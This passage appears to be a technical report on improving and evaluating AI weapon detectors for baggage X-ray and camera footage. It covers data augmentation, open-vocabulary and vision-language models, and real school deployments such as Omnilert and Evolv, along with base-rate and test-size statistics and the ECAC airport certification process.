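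Training on more weapon images can also cause new false alarms. A detector trained on 500 more revolvers may start to mark hair dryers and drills as weapons, so the team should also collect scans of these lookalikes and label them harmless. Zhang and colleagues added ordinary bags to PIDray for a similar reason.

Collecting only the errors noticed in daily use would bias the training data. A guard who opens a bag after a false alarm learns that the detector was wrong, but a miss usually leaves no record. If the team retrains only on false alarms, every new example teaches the detector to give lower scores. False alarms may then fall while recall gets worse, and the team could not tell from its daily records. To find misses, the team needs tests in which colleagues carry known objects past the detector. It should repeat both these tests and the old ones after each round of training, because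 training on new examples can make a detector worse at finding familiar objects.

Targeted collection works against known methods of concealment because it turns them into training examples. Suppose colleagues make 200 attempts to beat the detector, and 10 of their methods occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next attempt uses a new method at about 10/200, or 5%. This relies on the strong assumption that the next person chooses a method in the same way as the colleagues did. An attacker who deliberately avoids known methods will use a new one almost every time, so targeted collection gives no guarantee against the next method.

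### Threat images in harmless scans

Threat image projection (TIP) cuts a prohibited item out of one scan and inserts it into a scan of a harmless bag. This can turn a few clean images of a knife into thousands of training images with different surroundings.

To add an item to an X-ray image of a bag realistically, software has to multiply the fractions of the beam that the bag and the item let through. Mixup, a common technique for photographs, averages the two images instead. If a blade lets through 20% of the beam and the bag lets through 50%, the area where they overlap should let through 10%, but mixup with equal weights would show 35%. The blade would therefore look more transparent inside the bag than on its own.

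Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, convert the brightness I of each pixel into an attenuation φ, which measures how much the material weakens the beam. With I₀ as the brightness of the unobstructed beam, the calculation is

φ = −ln(I / I₀)

φ_combined = φ_item + φ_bag

I_combined = I₀ × exp(−φ_combined)

Adding attenuations is the same as multiplying the fractions of the beam that get through. The software accepts a position only if the whole item lies inside the bag. Wen and colleagues made 3,000 heavily overlapped images this way and used them to train a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about an image. Its average accuracy on questions about X-ray scans was 64.7% without the synthetic images and 72.8% with them in both stages of training. The gain is large for so few images, but some of it may come from having more training data. Training another copy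 of the model with 3,000 additional real scans instead would show how much the synthetic overlap contributed. The test measured answers to questions, so it doesn't show how much a detector's recall would improve.

### Mixing backgrounds

Another way to vary a bag's contents is to alter the background and leave the prohibited item alone. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *BGM*, do this with two operations. One copies patches of the bag that contain no prohibited item and blends them into other parts of the same image. The other blends in patches of random colour to imitate different materials. Both use the formula

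new pixel = α × patch pixel + (1 − α) × old pixel

where α is a random number that determines how opaque the patch is. During training, the software randomly applies one operation or both.

The table gives the mAP50:95 of a DETR-type detector on PIDray. Copy-Paste transfers labelled objects between images without modelling how X-rays combine.

| Training images | Easy set | Hidden set | All test images |
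|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.740 | 0.521 | 0.684 |
| With Mixup | 0.754 | 0.451 | 0.667 |
| With Copy-Paste | 0.754 | 0.464 | 0.673 |
| With BGM | 0.769 | 0.529 | 0.701 |

Mixup and Copy-Paste raised the score on easy images but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.07 on deliberately hidden items. Testing only on easy images would have made both techniques look helpful. BGM, which is meant to prepare detectors for clutter and overlap, raised both scores, but by only 0.008 on the hidden set.

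Physical realism probably doesn't explain BGM's gain. Its blending formula is a weighted average, like Mixup's. Random colour patches alone raised the overall score to 0.698, the same as patches of real background did. The patches may work by partly obscuring items, which would force the detector to use more of each item's features.

TIP did slightly better than BGM in the same study, with an overall score of 0.706. Combining the two raised the score to 0.717, so they seem to add different kinds of variation. Replacing the detector's backbone with a stronger one helped more than either method, raising the score to 0.761 overall and from 0.521 to 0.592 on the hidden set. Better features can therefore help more than extra variety in the training images, even for concealed items.

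### Placing rare items on contrasting materials

An item placed at random is often easy to detect, for example in an empty corner of the bag. *PAD-F* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) therefore places items from rare classes over objects that absorb X-rays very differently. It might put a plastic lighter, which appears faint, over a dense metal part of a laptop.

They then smooth the join with a technique called Poisson blending. It computes new pixel values f for the pasted region by minimising

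∬ |∇f − ∇g|² dx dy, with f equal to the background along the border

where g is the original image of the item and ∇ is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. The result keeps the item's internal pattern but matches the brightness of its surroundings at the edge.

HiXray's rarest class is non-metallic lighters. PAD-F, which also includes a network module that uses nearby objects as clues, raised the AP50 for lighters from 0.017 to 0.189 with RetinaNet and from 0.320 to 0.417 with Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN reached 0.412 with the synthetic images alone, so most of its gain came from them. Ordinary copying and pasting did not help a third detector, ATSS, whose AP50 for lighters was 0.283 without augmentation, 0.264 with Copy-Paste and 0.407 with PAD-F.

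The improvement for lighters hardly shows in Faster R-CNN's average over all eight classes, which rose from 0.842 to 0.852. The class with the second-lowest score fell from 0.710 to 0.680. PAD-F also reuses the lighters already in the training set, so it can help a detector find the same lighters in harder places but doesn't add new designs.

### New views from CT volumes and game engines

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small cube of an object absorbs X-rays. Software can rotate the resulting volume and calculate what a flat scan would show from any angle:

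I = I₀ × exp(−sum of μ_i × d_i)

Here μ_i is the absorption of cube i, and d_i is the distance the ray travels through it. Turning one scanned object in steps of 10 degrees about a single axis gives 36 views. The views are realistic because they come from the object's measured interior, but they all show the same object.

Velayudhan and colleagues used about 25,000 images of this kind to train STING-BEE, their VLM for baggage scans. They also trained it on other data, so its overall scores don't show how much the projections helped.

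A game engine can similarly produce varied training scenes for detectors that work on camera footage. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* shows characters carrying rifles, pistols, machetes and axes, seen from several angles and with different reflections. It demonstrates that such scenes are easy to vary but does not report any gain in detection from training on them.

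### Traces of the synthesis

Synthetic images can teach a detector to recognise the editing instead of the object. Wang and colleagues note that simple pasting leaves abrupt edges in X-ray images. If every pasted object in the training set is a weapon, these edges predict the label perfectly, and the detector may learn to rely on them. Poisson blending removes the abrupt edges but may leave a subtler trace. When a lighter is pasted over a laptop, for example, the blending keeps only the lighter's own pattern, whereas in a real scan the laptop's circuits would show through the lighter.

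A test on images made with the same software can't reveal this problem. In OPIXray, for example, software inserted the blades in both the training and test images, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the insertion. The gains on PIDray are better evidence, because its test images show items that were physically inside the bags.

Developers can test whether a detector relies on traces of pasting by inserting harmless objects with the same software used to insert weapons. If the detector marks a pasted shoe as a knife but ignores a shoe that was really in the bag, it is relying on those traces. Developers can also prevent this by pasting harmless objects into the training images as often as weapons, so that signs of pasting no longer predict the label.

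### Synthetic outliers

The methods above produce more examples of known classes. SynOE-OD, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026), instead gives the detector an extra class for everything unknown. VOS creates artificial unknowns as points in feature space, but SynOE-OD adds them to the training images, so the detector can learn to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects as well as score them.

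The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 kinds, including animals and household items. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these objects onto empty road or in place of known objects such as cars. They then used Grounding DINO, a text-prompted detector, to check each result and draw a tight box around the new object. This produced 15,604 synthetic unknown objects in 10,702 images.

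The check matters because the generator sometimes produces the wrong object. In 1,307 cases, it replaced a car with another car, which without the check would have entered the training data as an unknown object. Restoring the original images raised the detector's AP for cars from 0.510 to 0.547.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the detector on photographs with real unexpected objects. For comparison, they trained an ordinary detector on the known classes and counted every box it drew as a report of an unknown object.

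| Detector | RoadObstacle, recall | RoadObstacle, false alarms | RoadAnomaly, recall | RoadAnomaly, false alarms | mAP50:95, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5% | 144 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 0.422 |
| VOS | 2.9% | 17 | 39.8% | 2,359 | 0.420 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% | 471 | 57.3% | 1,222 | 0.406 |

SynOE-OD found far more of the objects in RoadObstacle than the ordinary detector did. Most of these objects are small and lie on the road ahead, as in the synthetic images. On RoadAnomaly, which has unfamiliar viewpoints and dense groups such as flocks of sheep, it found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector but raised far fewer false alarms. Real objects carry no traces of Stable Diffusion, so the detector must have learned more than how to recognise those traces.

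Twenty of the 90 kinds of object used in training also appeared in the test sets, which could have inflated the results. Removing them lowered the AP on RoadObstacle from 0.487 to 0.472, while removing 20 unrelated kinds instead lowered it to 0.483. The overlap therefore accounts for only about 0.01 of the score.

A similar method would be harder to use on baggage because most unfamiliar objects in a bag are harmless, whereas almost any unexpected object on a road matters to a driver. The label given to synthetic unknowns also determines what the detector learns. Wu and colleagues trained a detector to draw no box around them, while SynOE-OD trains it to raise an alert. Neither label teaches the detector to distinguish an unfamiliar weapon from an unfamiliar toy.

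### A new class from a few examples

Few-shot learning adds a class to a detector using perhaps ten or thirty labelled examples. *Beyond Few-shot Object Detection* (2024) surveys many methods. One of the simplest, from *Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection* (2020), first trains a Faster R-CNN on classes with plenty of images. It then freezes all the weights except those in the last layers, which assign the class and adjust the box, and retrains these on a small set with equal numbers of old and new examples. Adjusting only a few weights makes it harder for the detector to memorise the examples.

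On 20 new classes from COCO, this method reached an mAP50:95 of 0.100 with ten examples per class and 0.137 with thirty. These scores are low, but a detector that has never been given a class can't label objects as that class at all.

If the frozen layers discard the details that distinguish a crossbow from an umbrella, retraining the last layers can't recover them. Few-shot learning also doesn't ensure coverage within a class, because ten scans of one crossbow show only one design. Velayudhan and colleagues point out that few-shot threat detectors remain closed-set. After learning to find crossbows, the detector would need new examples for the next unfamiliar weapon.

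### Text labels in place of training images

An open-vocabulary detector can search for a class that has no labelled boxes in its training data. It builds on models such as CLIP, which learn from large collections of images with captions. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers, v, and a text into another, t. Training makes the lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others. The detector can then score each region of an image against each class name:

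score = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. To add the class "crossbow", an operator only has to type the word. The training captions already paired that word with photographs of crossbows, so it replaces labelled examples.

This can work well on camera images. Grounding DINO reached an mAP50:95 of 0.483 on the road obstacles without special training, and 0.543 after training on the synthetic outliers. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the name of the extra class affects the score. Changing it from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised the score on RoadAnomaly from 0.214 to 0.269, but lowered it slightly on another dataset.

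Text labels transfer less well to X-ray scans because the models learned what "pliers" means mainly from photographs. In a scan, pliers have artificial colours and little surface texture, and other objects show through them. Wen and colleagues tested Grounding DINO on PIDray without training it on X-ray images and measured an mAP50 of only 0.175. Michael and colleagues adapted the same detector to baggage by training it on X-ray images, but this requires the labelled scans that text was supposed to replace.

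Training on some X-ray classes can help with others. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) introduced OVXD, which adapts CLIP to baggage scans. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?*, compared it with other detectors on classes that OVXD's test protocol treats as new. The scores are AP50:

| Detector | Scissors | Wrench | Pliers |
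|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RegionCLIP, not designed for X-ray | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| OVXD | 0.169 | 0.462 | 0.064 |
| GSR-8B, Peng and colleagues' own model | 0.242 | 0.505 | 0.101 |

The results for wrenches show that a name can partly replace labelled examples once a model has adapted to X-ray images. But the scores for pliers remain very low, even though pliers are also metal tools with a distinctive shape.

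### VLMs on X-ray scans

A VLM can also describe a scan or answer questions about it. STING-BEE connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model through a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. Velayudhan and colleagues trained it on scans and captions from STCray. STING-BEE can name the prohibited items in a bag, answer questions and give an item's location as four coordinates written as text.

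STING-BEE was tested on more than 60,000 scans from three collections it had not trained on, SIXray, PIDray and COMPASS-XP. The models had to name the prohibited items without locating them. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). STING-BEE's F1 was 34.69 out of 100, and the next best model, MiniGPT-v2, scored 18.45. Since the other models had no comparable training on baggage scans, the gap suggests that such training helps even when the scanner and some of the classes are new. STING-BEE's score is still far too low for screening, as it is about what a model with 40% precision and 31% recall would get.

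Later tests were less favourable to STING-BEE. Wen and colleagues measured an F1 of 8.7 for it on PIDray, below the 22.6 of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM. LLaVA 1.5 also beat it with 12.5, although in the original test LLaVA had scored 7.44 to STING-BEE's 34.69. The original test pooled three datasets, and the prompts may also have differed, so STING-BEE's advantage seems to depend heavily on how researchers test it.

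Velayudhan and colleagues show general-purpose models failing on two baggage scans, one with a blade and one with a 3D-printed gun. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro described both bags without mentioning the weapon, and LLaVA-NeXT took the scans for medical images. Two selected examples can't establish how often the models failed, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro several times.

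In late 2025, Peng and colleagues published a broader test, DualXrayBench, with 1,594 questions about pairs of scans, one taken from above and one from the side. Models had to count objects, judge their positions and identify partly hidden ones.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSR-8B | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 49.3% |
| STING-BEE | 23.8% |

GSR-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B trained further on 44,019 examples from the same source as the questions, which gives it an advantage over the general models. STING-BEE was trained on single views, so the paired scans were new to it. The second view helped mainly after training. InternVL3.5-8B, another general model, gained 2.2 percentage points from the second view before training on the new examples and 5.1 points afterwards.

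DualXrayBench gives only indirect evidence about weapon detection. Its classes are everyday items such as phones, liquids, chargers and umbrellas, with no guns or knives. Many of its questions are about where objects are rather than what they are. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what late-2026 models can do.

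## Weapon detectors in use and how to test them

A benchmark tests a detector on existing images. In a school or airport, the performance of an installed system also depends on where the cameras or scanners are, which confidence threshold the operator sets and how staff respond to an alarm. A gap in the training data is therefore only one possible cause of failure.

### Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and injuring others before he shot himself. The school had Omnilert, software that scans footage from existing security cameras for guns, but it raised no alert before the shooting. Better training data could have helped only if a camera connected to the software had recorded the gun.

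Omnilert maintains that no camera running its software had a view of the gun used in the Antioch High shooting. According to the company's statement, which appears in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and the only one in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understood that the gunman had kept the weapon hidden until the shooting.

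The school district gave a slightly different explanation. In Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, from the week of the shooting, a spokesman blamed the location and the position of the cameras. A later lawsuit, quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, says he stated that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read".

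If the camera pointed elsewhere, no detector could have found the gun. If the gunman was in the picture but far away, the gun was visible but small, and a detector trained on more small, distant guns might have done better. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a 20-centimetre handgun seen side-on spans about 38 pixels at 5 metres and 10 pixels at 20 metres.

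It is therefore unclear whether the gun was visible to a monitored camera. The company and the district both blame the camera's position, making it the best-supported cause, but both have an interest in the answer. The cafeteria camera's footage could settle the question. Omnilert adds that the same camera later flagged police officers' guns. This is good evidence that the software was running, but the officers may have been closer to the camera or held their guns in clearer view.

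In May 2026, a student wounded by the gunman sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* (2026) explains that Omnilert could be liable if it failed to warn schools how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance, even if its software worked as designed. The student alleges that Omnilert removed the phrase "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting. The district has since connected more cameras to the software and bought walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv.

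### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when it flagged a 16-year-old who was eating crisps with three friends after football practice. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

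The students say in their lawsuit that eight officers then ran towards them, several with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and found, according to The Banner, that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that extended slightly beyond the fingers, rather than to the crisp packet alone. Matthews (2026) adds in *What is Omnilalert?* that the object's reflective surface contributed. A detector that partly relies on how people hold a gun would make this kind of error. But neither account mentions a test that varied the hand and the packet separately, so it is unclear which mattered more.

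The false alarm then led to an armed response because of how people handled the alert. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although only the district's safety office was supposed to act on it. The investigators couldn't confirm that staff had received training before the system went live, because the district provided no attendance records. They recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that it hold training twice a year.

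The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If so, only a threshold above 0.9 would have suppressed the alert, and it would also have discarded every real gun that scored below it.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. They allege that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want a court to stop the district and police from using Omnilert until there is adequate verification and training.

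They also allege that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags required a police call (4% × 1% = 0.04%). The rest were not all detector errors, because some alerts involved replica guns, which a camera system could hardly be expected to tell from real ones.

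The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. The student's grandfather disagrees and has questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out unequal error rates, because a detector that never receives a person's race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish against darker skin or clothing. Comparing false alarms per hour of footage for different groups would test this.

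Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. In the district's update, a county councilman says he had seen examples in which the system "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the update doesn't describe them. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI detection system in another district identified six real firearms. Those are real successes, but calculating the system's recall also requires the number of firearms it missed. Recall was 100% if people displayed only those six guns in front of the cameras, but 30% if they displayed twenty.

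### Evolv and the Hempfield trial

Cameras can't see a gun in a pocket or backpack. Two systems are designed to find hidden weapons with electromagnetic signals instead of images. One is Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry.

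In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had made false claims about its scanners, which were then in more than 800 schools. It alleged that the scanners had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Gizmodo instead reports that the false alarm rate doubled. If 50% is the share of people who set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

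The threshold was part of the problem, because one setting missed the knife and another overwhelmed the staff. But the trade-off is this severe only if knives and school supplies produce similar readings, and in that case more training data could help only if the sensor records something that distinguishes them. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms.

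The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts and bars it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy. Evolv still added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026), but these sales don't show that its scanners are accurate.

Gizmodo reports that in a New York subway trial, Evolv's scanners found 12 knives and no guns in 30 days and raised 118 false alarms. About 9% of all alarms (12/130) were genuine. The trial couldn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many weapons passed through unnoticed.

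The second system, Wi-AI, analyses how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Its developer, CurvePoint, installed it at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania in December 2025. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in the company's laboratory tests. CurvePoint had trained Wi-AI on handguns and long guns but not on knives. Its chief executive, Skip Smith, acknowledged that a real school might contain weapons or ways of hiding them that the training had not covered.

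The school had switched Wi-AI off by November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The system had trouble distinguishing weapons from harmless objects such as binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent said its accuracy was not near the 95% the school had hoped for.

Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and stressed that Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment. That is a fair point, since trials are meant to find such problems. The district will get its money back and is open to testing the technology again. For now, it relies on OpenGate walk-through detectors, which it is also adding to its five elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

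The move from laboratory to school may have made the system's error rate worse, but the system would have been hard to use even if it had matched its laboratory results. Reese quotes a superintendent from a neighbouring pilot district who notes that 1,000 students may enter a high school within 20 to 25 minutes. If 4% of them set off a false alarm, staff would have to deal with 40 alarms, or about one every half-minute.

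Binders and water bottles caused false alarms in both systems, although the two work differently and come from different companies. This suggests that such objects are hard to distinguish from weapons using electromagnetic signals in general. Both companies may instead have trained on too few examples of school supplies, but CurvePoint collected data at the school for months, which makes that explanation less likely for its system.

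### Why most alarms are false

Consider a detector with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is 40 times lower than Wi-AI's laboratory figure. If it screens a million people and one of them has a weapon, the expected number of true detections is 0.95. The other 999,999 people set off about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

P(weapon | alarm) = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

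where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of people who carry a weapon. Here it comes to about one in 1,050. The next table keeps recall at 95% and varies the other two numbers:

| People with a weapon | Genuine alarms, f = 0.1% | Genuine alarms, f = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 19% |

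Improving recall barely changes the share of alarms that are genuine. In the first example, 100% recall would raise that share only from one in 1,050 to one in 1,000, while halving the false alarm rate would double it.

A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are genuine. If each alarm leads to a one-minute bag check, a thousand false alarms per million people take about 17 hours to check, which an airport may find acceptable, but the same detector is dangerous if each alarm brings armed police. A second check can also remove most false alarms. If a reviewer correctly dismisses 99% of them and wrongly dismisses 5% of the genuine ones, about 10 false alarms per million people remain and the expected number of detections falls from 0.95 to 0.90. This works only if a dismissal stops the response, which it failed to do at Kenwood.

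For cameras, the unit of the false alarm rate, such as per frame or per day, matters as much as the number. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools. If software analysed one frame per second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would process 342 million frames daily. A false alarm on one frame in a million would produce 342 false alarms a day.

### Withholding what the detector may not know

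Weapons are also too rare for ordinary use to measure recall. At one weapon per million people, an operator would have to screen 300 million people to encounter 300 weapons. So testers have to bring the weapons themselves, and their choice of weapons largely determines the result.

An ordinary test set, even one free of near-copies of the training images, mostly contains designs and scanners that the detector already knows. The earlier idea of leaving one method of concealment out of training works for designs and scanners too:

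| Group withheld | What recall on it estimates | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon design | Performance on a design that the developers never obtained | A detector trained on other examples of that design |
| A type of concealment | Performance when someone hides an item in a new way | A detector trained on that type, tested on the same scans |
| A scanner model | Performance after the operator buys a new machine | The same bags on a familiar scanner |

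Comparing a detector trained without a particular gun design to one trained with it shows whether the design's novelty causes the misses. If the first detector finds 61% of guns of that design and the second finds 94%, most of the first detector's misses come from the gap in its training data. If the second finds only 63%, the design is hard to detect even with training examples, and collecting more will probably not help much.

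Pre-trained models make it harder to test detectors on unfamiliar weapons. Removing all revolvers from a set of camera images doesn't make revolvers new to a model already trained on millions of internet photographs. Testers need to either know what the original training data contained or use objects made after it was collected.

The test should also include harmless lookalikes, such as the metal brackets in the Durham test, and the objects that people carry at the site. Scanning students' binders and water bottles in a laboratory for a few mornings could have revealed the trouble at Hempfield in advance.

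### The worst group beside the average

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested a Cascade R-CNN detector on PIDray's hidden set. Its mAP was 0.633, but its AP was only 0.357 for batons, 0.332 for bullets and 0.125 for lighters. They note that detectors sometimes do worse on more dangerous items than on less dangerous ones, and they recommend analysing results by class. Someone trying to evade a detector may be able to choose the case it handles worst, so a test report should state the lowest group score next to the average.

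However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a detector had a true recall of 90% for each of 20 types of concealment, and each type were tested in 50 trials, the worst type would typically show a recall of about 82% by chance alone. Testers can check a low score by running new trials of that type. If recall stays near 82% instead of rising to about 90%, the weakness is probably real.

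### What 300 trials can establish

A detector that finds every weapon in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector misses nothing in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise this bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

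The same formula applies to false alarms. If 300 harmless bags produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 per million bags. A test needs far more harmless bags than weapons to support a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Repeated scans of one gun, like frames from one video clip, are not independent. If testers scan 10 guns 30 times each, and the detector recognises each gun either every time or never, they have effectively run only 10 trials. A perfect result then shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 26% of the gun designs the testers sampled from.

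The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 300 trials are spread evenly over 20 types of concealment, each type gets 15, and even with no misses, the miss rate for any particular type could be as high as 18%. Lowering that bound to 1% for every type would take nearly 6,000 trials without a miss. The trials give no bound for types of concealment that weren't tested.

A test result can also become outdated. Changing the sensitivity, as the school with the Evolv scanner did, changes both recall and the false alarm rate. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes one way to track such changes, using standard sets of bags to measure both rates and a test object for daily checks. The object contains several simulated explosives surrounded by common materials such as food and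 clothes. A weapon detector's operator could similarly repeat a fixed set of trials after each software update.

### Red teams that adapt

A red team is a group that tries to get test objects past the system at the operator's request and can change its approach after each result. The operator gives the team harmless replicas that look like weapons to the sensor, sets legal and safety limits, and warns everyone who might otherwise respond to an alarm.

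Repeating a successful attempt helps to show whether the detector has a consistent weakness or made an ordinary error. For example, a team might make 200 varied attempts and get 12 objects through, a recall of 94%. If 8 of the 12 used the same type of concealment, the team repeats that type 50 times. Thirty misses would mean a recall of 40% and a serious weakness, while three would suggest that the first result was mostly luck. The team should also carry the same objects unconcealed, the kind of comparison missing from the Squad X story.

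The operator should report the first round and the later rounds separately. The first estimates how the system performs against people who know little about it, and the later ones show how much it helps them to know more. The 300-trial bound doesn't apply to the later rounds, because the team chooses each attempt based on earlier results. After the developers retrain the detector, a new team should test it, because the first team's ideas are now in the training data. Publishing rates by broad category informs buyers without revealing the methods that worked.

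Testers should be independent of the company that makes the product. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv advertised a report as "fully independent" even though the company had helped design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report.

Testing the detector alone would not have prevented the response at Kenwood. A district can rehearse the whole procedure without a weapon or new software by sending a mock alert, cancelling it two minutes later and counting how many recipients still treat it as real.

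### The European standard

European governments test automated weapon detection for airports through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). Its standard covers automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), which search scans of cabin baggage for items such as guns and knives. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe ECAC's testing method as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for object detection algorithms.

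ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes how laboratories in the participating countries test equipment by common methods, so that national authorities don't each have to repeat the work. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contribute to the programme, and the US Transportation Security Administration joined as an associate in June 2025. According to a flow chart from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a manufacturer requests a test, ECAC assigns the system to a test centre, and a management group reviews the centre's report. If the system meets the standard, ECAC adds it to a public list.

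ECAC's list of 28 July 2026 has two entries, and both meet APIDS Standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). The first entry, listed in January 2026, is SeeTrue's software on a scanner from Analogic and Rapiscan. The second, added in April, is Smiths Detection's software on its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. Both use CT scanners, so scores on benchmarks of 2D X-ray images don't apply directly to either system.

Each result is valid only for the listed configuration, which includes the scanner model, the detection software version and even the trays' part numbers. This precision makes sense because a detector may behave differently when its images change. A manufacturer can change a listed configuration only if the management group first agrees that the change doesn't affect detection.

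Equipment that passes the test becomes eligible for approval in the European Union, but ECAC leaves the approval itself to national authorities. The result is therefore not an ECAC certification, although Bielby (2026) calls it one in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. A country can also approve a system separately, as the Netherlands had already done for Smiths' software in 2024 after tests by the Dutch research organisation TNO, according to ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier* (2024).

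Bielby reports that the Smiths system is approved for "alarm-only" screening, in which staff look only at the images that the system flags. This saves a great deal of work, but staff have no chance to notice an item that the detector missed, so gaps in its coverage matter more than they would if staff looked at every image.

The public list doesn't give detection rates, false alarm rates or numbers of trials, and it doesn't name the test items. Readers therefore can't tell from the list whether the laboratories use weapon designs that the manufacturers have never seen, or whether anyone adapts their methods to try to beat the systems. *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from the Swiss research centre CASRA, notes that such systems work by comparison with data already available to the AI, so unfamiliar designs are an obvious thing to test.

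Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing miss rates by weapon would help people choose which one to carry. But ECAC could disclose whether its tests include withheld designs and how many independent trials a pass is based on, without revealing which items the systems miss.
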